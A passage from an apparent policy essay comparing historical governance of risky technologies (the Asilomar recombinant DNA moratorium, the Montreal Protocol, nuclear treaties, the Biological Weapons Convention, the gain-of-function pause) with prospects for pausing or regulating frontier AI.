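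Two other results bear on Evgeniou and Van der Heyden's plan. Treaties had larger effects when fewer countries negotiated them, and those that came out of UN agencies had no measurable effect, which is discouraging for a plan that begins with a new global organisation. The second result is more favourable to the plan. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports that effects were much smaller when researchers measured them from ratification rather than signing, and disappeared when they measured from entry into force. He concludes that treaties work by changing what governments think is normal, so the talks may matter more than the law. The pattern could also arise because governments change their policies shortly before they sign, or because good intentions fade.

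Governments often join treaties whose rules they would have followed anyway, which makes any treaty's effect hard to isolate. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts this problem but argues that a treaty can both attract willing countries and hold them to their promises. The review leaves out two-country treaties, and therefore most arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. An average for a whole field can also hide one treaty that worked very well.

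Statistics cannot show whether a treaty has made a rare catastrophe less likely. Suppose a treaty halves the annual chance of a nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Over 50 years, the chance of avoiding one rises from 61 to 78 per cent. That is an enormous benefit, but there would probably be no nuclear war either way, and we can observe only one history. It therefore makes sense to look at how particular agreements worked.

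### Recombinant DNA

The alarm about recombinant DNA came from the scientists working on it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces it to experiments planned by Janet Mertz and John Morrow, two graduate students in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. In July 1974 Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself.

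Biologists shared the narrow goal of continuing their research without letting something dangerous out of the laboratory. Their agreement was incompletely theorised, because they reached it without agreeing on how dangerous the research was. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) reports that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, thought everyone should simply get on with it. Cobb adds that most participants accepted rules because they feared that the federal government would otherwise impose harsher ones.

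Scientists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA research at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Berg and his fellow organisers counted 155 participants, 21 of them journalists, in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. The participants debated a draft section by section and voted by show of hands. The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), matched four levels of risk with four levels of containment. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and treated all their waste. A few experiments stayed off limits, including any with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. Precautions would be strict at first and change as knowledge improved.

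Some of the safeguards did not exist yet, so participants held extra workshops in their free time at the conference to design bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. This approach was named differential technology development decades later.

The conference was weaker on institutions. The organisers dropped a section of the draft that the conference had never discussed and attached their own outline of ways to monitor compliance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, filled this gap by issuing guidelines in 1976. Every institution that takes NIH money must follow them, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that companies without NIH money have complied voluntarily. In Europe, the European Molecular Biology Organization played a similar advisory role, according to Cassata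 and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

The general halt lasted about seven months, and the research led to many advances, including human insulin made by bacteria and new vaccines. The NIH later relaxed many of the rules. Imperiale and Casadevall think the original fears were greatly overstated. If so, the case is good evidence that scientists can agree to stop and on how to start again, but poor evidence that their precautions would have contained a truly dangerous organism.

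The biologists also missed a good deal. Cobb reports that nobody discussed weapons, although members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had found out that Stanford and another university had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. If this had come out, the meeting would have looked like a way of getting rich. An undisclosed patent later contributed to the cancellation of the SPICE balloon test. *Taking responsibility* argues that leaving scientists to govern themselves, as Asilomar did, gave them freedom at first but led to public distrust in the long run.

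### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaties set a goal first and rules second, as Evgeniou and Van der Heyden recommend. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed to protecting the ozone layer but, as the WTO notes, set no controls on any particular chemical. The Montreal Protocol added the rules two years later. The treaties are the best precedent for putting goals first, but their goal was a physical condition that scientists could measure, and nobody had to agree on values to want it.

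The Montreal Protocol also followed action by one country. According to an OECD chronology, chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) might destroy ozone, and the United States banned them in most aerosol cans in 1978, eleven years before the protocol took effect.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Suppose a country saves $100 million a year by staying out, because CFCs are cheap, but loses $20 million in trade for every tenth of the world market that joins. It saves money by staying out until members make up half the market. After that, each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest. These invented figures show why a treaty can start with a couple of dozen signatories and end up with every country in the world.

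Poorer countries were also rewarded with ten more years to comply, and from 1990 the Multilateral Fund helped them pay for new equipment. It is hard to say whether the threat or the money did more. The members also set up a procedure for dealing with countries that missed their targets. A United Nations handbook lists this procedure and the measures that might follow.

Industry kept making refrigerators and air conditioners, using substitutes for CFCs. Chemical companies could earn money from the substitutes, which made it easier to accept the end of CFCs. The halt to CFCs was permanent but gradual. The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 the members agreed to phase them out by 2000.

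Countries have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026), a Hungarian news report that cites the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The size of the ozone hole still varies with the weather. It was among the smallest in decades in 2025, but the largest in ten years in 2026. American scientists quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) said the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. They still expect the ozone hole to recover by the 2070s.

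Even so, the regime has needed changes. Hydrofluorocarbons, one family of substitutes, do not deplete the ozone layer, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. Governments extended the protocol to these gases in 2016, as Wang (2026) reports in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that rising emissions from chemicals used as industrial ingredients, along with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

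There has also been cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for years, although governments were declaring almost no production. Air samples later pointed to eastern China as a major source, and emissions then fell. EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group, says the episode exposed several weaknesses in the protocol's institutions. The WMO warned in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) that the monitoring network used to detect these emissions is now shrinking. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, published a request to prepare new monitoring sites, with a 2026 budget of just $100,000.

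### Nuclear technology

In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, develop peaceful uses and inspect all countries. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and it wanted to keep the veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

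On paper, the plan had all the parts of a combined approach. Both governments said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, the proposed institution was far stronger than anything proposed for AI today, and peaceful research would have continued. But the plan lacked a sequence of steps that both sides could safely follow. Either the Americans would have had to give up their advantage before knowing whether inspections worked, or the Soviets would have had to open their country and reveal its secrets to a rival that still had the bomb. Historians disagree about whether either government ever expected the plan to succeed.

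Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted fewer nuclear rivals, while other governments wanted reactors or an assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb.

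IAEA inspectors rely on a kind of bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A large plant might process 8 tonnes a year, and if its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore use cameras, seals and unannounced visits as well as measurements.

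Bookkeeping only covers what a government declares. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on wider inspection powers for countries willing to accept them. Sharing the technology had risks too. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first test in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its small arsenal before joining in 1991.

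American and Soviet negotiators had to find limits that each side could check. In 1958 the two countries and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States soon followed. A lasting limit came only with the partial test ban of 1963.

The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, and each side promised not to interfere with the satellites that the other used to count them. But the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on a missile, so both countries fitted several to each. Like the banks under the Basel rules, they complied with the limit while the danger grew in ways it did not cover.

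Later treaties did better. Under a 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 medium-range missiles while inspectors from the other country watched. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though much of that decline was due to the end of the Cold War. The decline depended on relations between the two governments, which have since worsened. The United States left the 1987 agreement in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

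### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was any treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. It has a clearer goal and more support than most treaties, and Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 members.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but allows research for peaceful or protective purposes. It has no inspectors. If it did, they would have to judge intentions as well as check equipment, because a scientist growing anthrax for a vaccine may use the same equipment as one growing it for a bomb. A government that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused government may have a veto.

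The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of its work behind a civilian front. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not inspect the site, and Russia did not admit to it until 1992.

The Soviet leaders may never have shared the convention's goal, but other governments had no good way of finding out. In 2001 negotiators came close to adding inspections, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would learn the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories without catching determined cheats.

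Imperiale and Casadevall are more positive. They point out that in fifty years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent. The norm may well have contributed to that, as may the fact that germs act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own troops.

The convention could still help with newer dangers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that existing international law, including the convention, already provides a basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Governments would only need to clarify this, but even that is hard to agree on at present.

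### The pause on gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams reported altering a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014 several accidents at American government laboratories made the subject urgent again. That October the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals.

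The pause affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later let roughly half of them continue. It was to end once a new policy for reviewing such research was in place. In that respect it resembled the "regulatory" pause some people proposed for AI in 2023. During the pause, an advisory board held meetings and consultants compared the risks and benefits. In December 2017 the government introduced a review process for the riskiest projects and resumed funding.

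The review system that the pause produced was disappointing. Reviewers examined only a handful of projects in the following years, mostly in private, and critics complained that the definition of research needing review was too narrow. The government issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, when it was about to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until the replacement was ready.

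Scientists never agreed on a goal beyond preventing pandemics. Some virologists thought gain-of-function experiments would help them recognise dangerous viruses in nature, while their critics thought the experiments were the most likely way to start a pandemic. The argument over whether a laboratory accident caused Covid-19 made compromise harder. Cobb, who considers the laboratory-accident claim mistaken, attended an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025 and noticed that participants hardly discussed gain-of-function work, even though the organisers had asked them to.

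The pause also covered only federal money. A private laboratory or a foreign government could carry on, and nobody had to tell Washington.

### Which part was missing

| Case | Shared goal | Institution | Innovation that continued | Halt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Safe research | Funders' guidelines | Gene cloning, with weakened bacteria | About seven months; longer for some work | Large benefits; danger probably overestimated |
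| Montreal Protocol | Protect the ozone layer | Trade limits, fund, reporting | Substitute chemicals | Permanent, in stages | Strong success, with some cheating |
| Baruch Plan | Abolition, in words | Never created | Peaceful nuclear research | None | Failure |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fewer nuclear powers | IAEA inspections | Nuclear power | Ban on new nuclear powers | Few new nuclear powers; some secret programmes |
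| American–Soviet arms control | Avoid nuclear war | Satellites, later inspectors | New weapons, within limits | Testing pause, launcher freeze | Mixed; smaller arsenals after the 1980s |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No biological weapons | No inspectors | Peaceful and defensive biology | Permanent ban on weapons | Huge secret Soviet programme; no known attack between states |
| Gain-of-function pause | Disputed | Weak review process | Most virology | Three years | No lasting settlement |

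The failures had different causes. The Baruch Plan had no safe order of steps, the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the gain-of-function pause lacked both agreement and reach. In Iraq the inspectors had too little access, and in North Korea they raised the alarm but nobody was willing or able to stop the programme. Shared values made little difference. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed no more about religion, property or freedom of speech in 1987 than in 1946, but by then each had ways to check on the other.

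Continued innovation mattered most where it gave people something to switch to. Weakened bacteria let biologists return to work, and substitutes let chemical companies stay in business. Civilian reactors worked less well as an alternative, because they brought some countries closer to building a bomb.

Almost every case also included a halt. The biologists' moratorium gave them time to write rules and think of safer bacteria. The ozone treaty slowly and permanently banned a group of products. The missile freeze of 1972 gave negotiators a fixed number to reduce. These cases count against treating a pause and a combined approach as opposites, as many people on both sides of the AI debate do. A halt seems to have worked best when it covered something specific and somebody was building an institution during it. The nuclear testing pause of 1958 was specific but had no agreed means of verification,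 and it lasted less than three years. The gain-of-function pause shows that a halt can allow time to build an institution without producing a good one.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The fame of these cases is a reason to be careful with them. Historians write about the Montreal Protocol because it worked and about the Baruch Plan because it failed dramatically. Unremarkable agreements that partly worked, and technologies that nobody thought to regulate, get less attention. There are also too few cases to show which conditions matter. Even if success depended only on three yes-or-no conditions, such as having few producers, easily detected cheating and a good substitute, there would be eight possible combinations and only six technologies or activities to compare, counting AI.

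| | Producers | Detecting a breach | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories at first | Fairly easy through grants and publications | Weakened bacteria |
| CFCs | A small number of chemical companies | Easy with air samples | Other chemicals |
| Nuclear weapons | Few states | Easy for large plants and missiles, hard for secret sites | Protection by an ally, for some countries |
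| Biological weapons | Few states, using common equipment | Very hard | Other weapons |
| Gain-of-function research | Few specialised laboratories | Hard without control of funding | Disputed |
| Frontier AI | A few companies | Easy for large data centres, hard for methods and copies | Existing models and specialised tools, for some uses |

Frontier AI most clearly meets the condition of having few producers, and its supply chain is even narrower than the one for CFCs. But training AI to a given level of capability takes fewer resources every year, a problem that the CFC treaty did not face.

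The prospects for detection are more mixed for AI. Satellites can spot large data centres as easily as missile silos, but software can't be tracked the way the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, because copying a model leaves the original in place. Nor does AI development release anything like illegal CFCs, which anyone with the right instruments could detect in the atmosphere. A secret AI project might therefore be hard to detect, more like a Soviet biological weapons laboratory than a nuclear reactor.

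Finding a substitute is the hardest condition to meet. A new refrigerant only had to keep food cold. The run-only chips of the "hardwired pause" are perhaps the nearest equivalent, because customers could go on using AI, but they would not give developers what they are competing for, a more capable model than anyone else has.

Commercial interests make the comparison with Asilomar particularly doubtful. In 1975 the biologists had nothing to sell apart from that patent. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while trying to catch up with Airbus. Cobb thinks the time to debate a technology is before large financial interests get involved, and that this time has already passed for AI. The Montreal Protocol is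 a partial counterexample, since CFCs were a large and profitable business when governments banned them.

The bigger difference may be how much time governments have. They agreed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about CFCs and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after Hiroshima. They corrected both regimes after failures, as with CFC-11 and Iraq. Mengesha doubts that AI will allow this kind of learning by doing, because accidents may be more severe and leave less time to respond. Amodei's warning about AI agents covered the next six to twelve months, about as long as the biologists needed to organise a conference.
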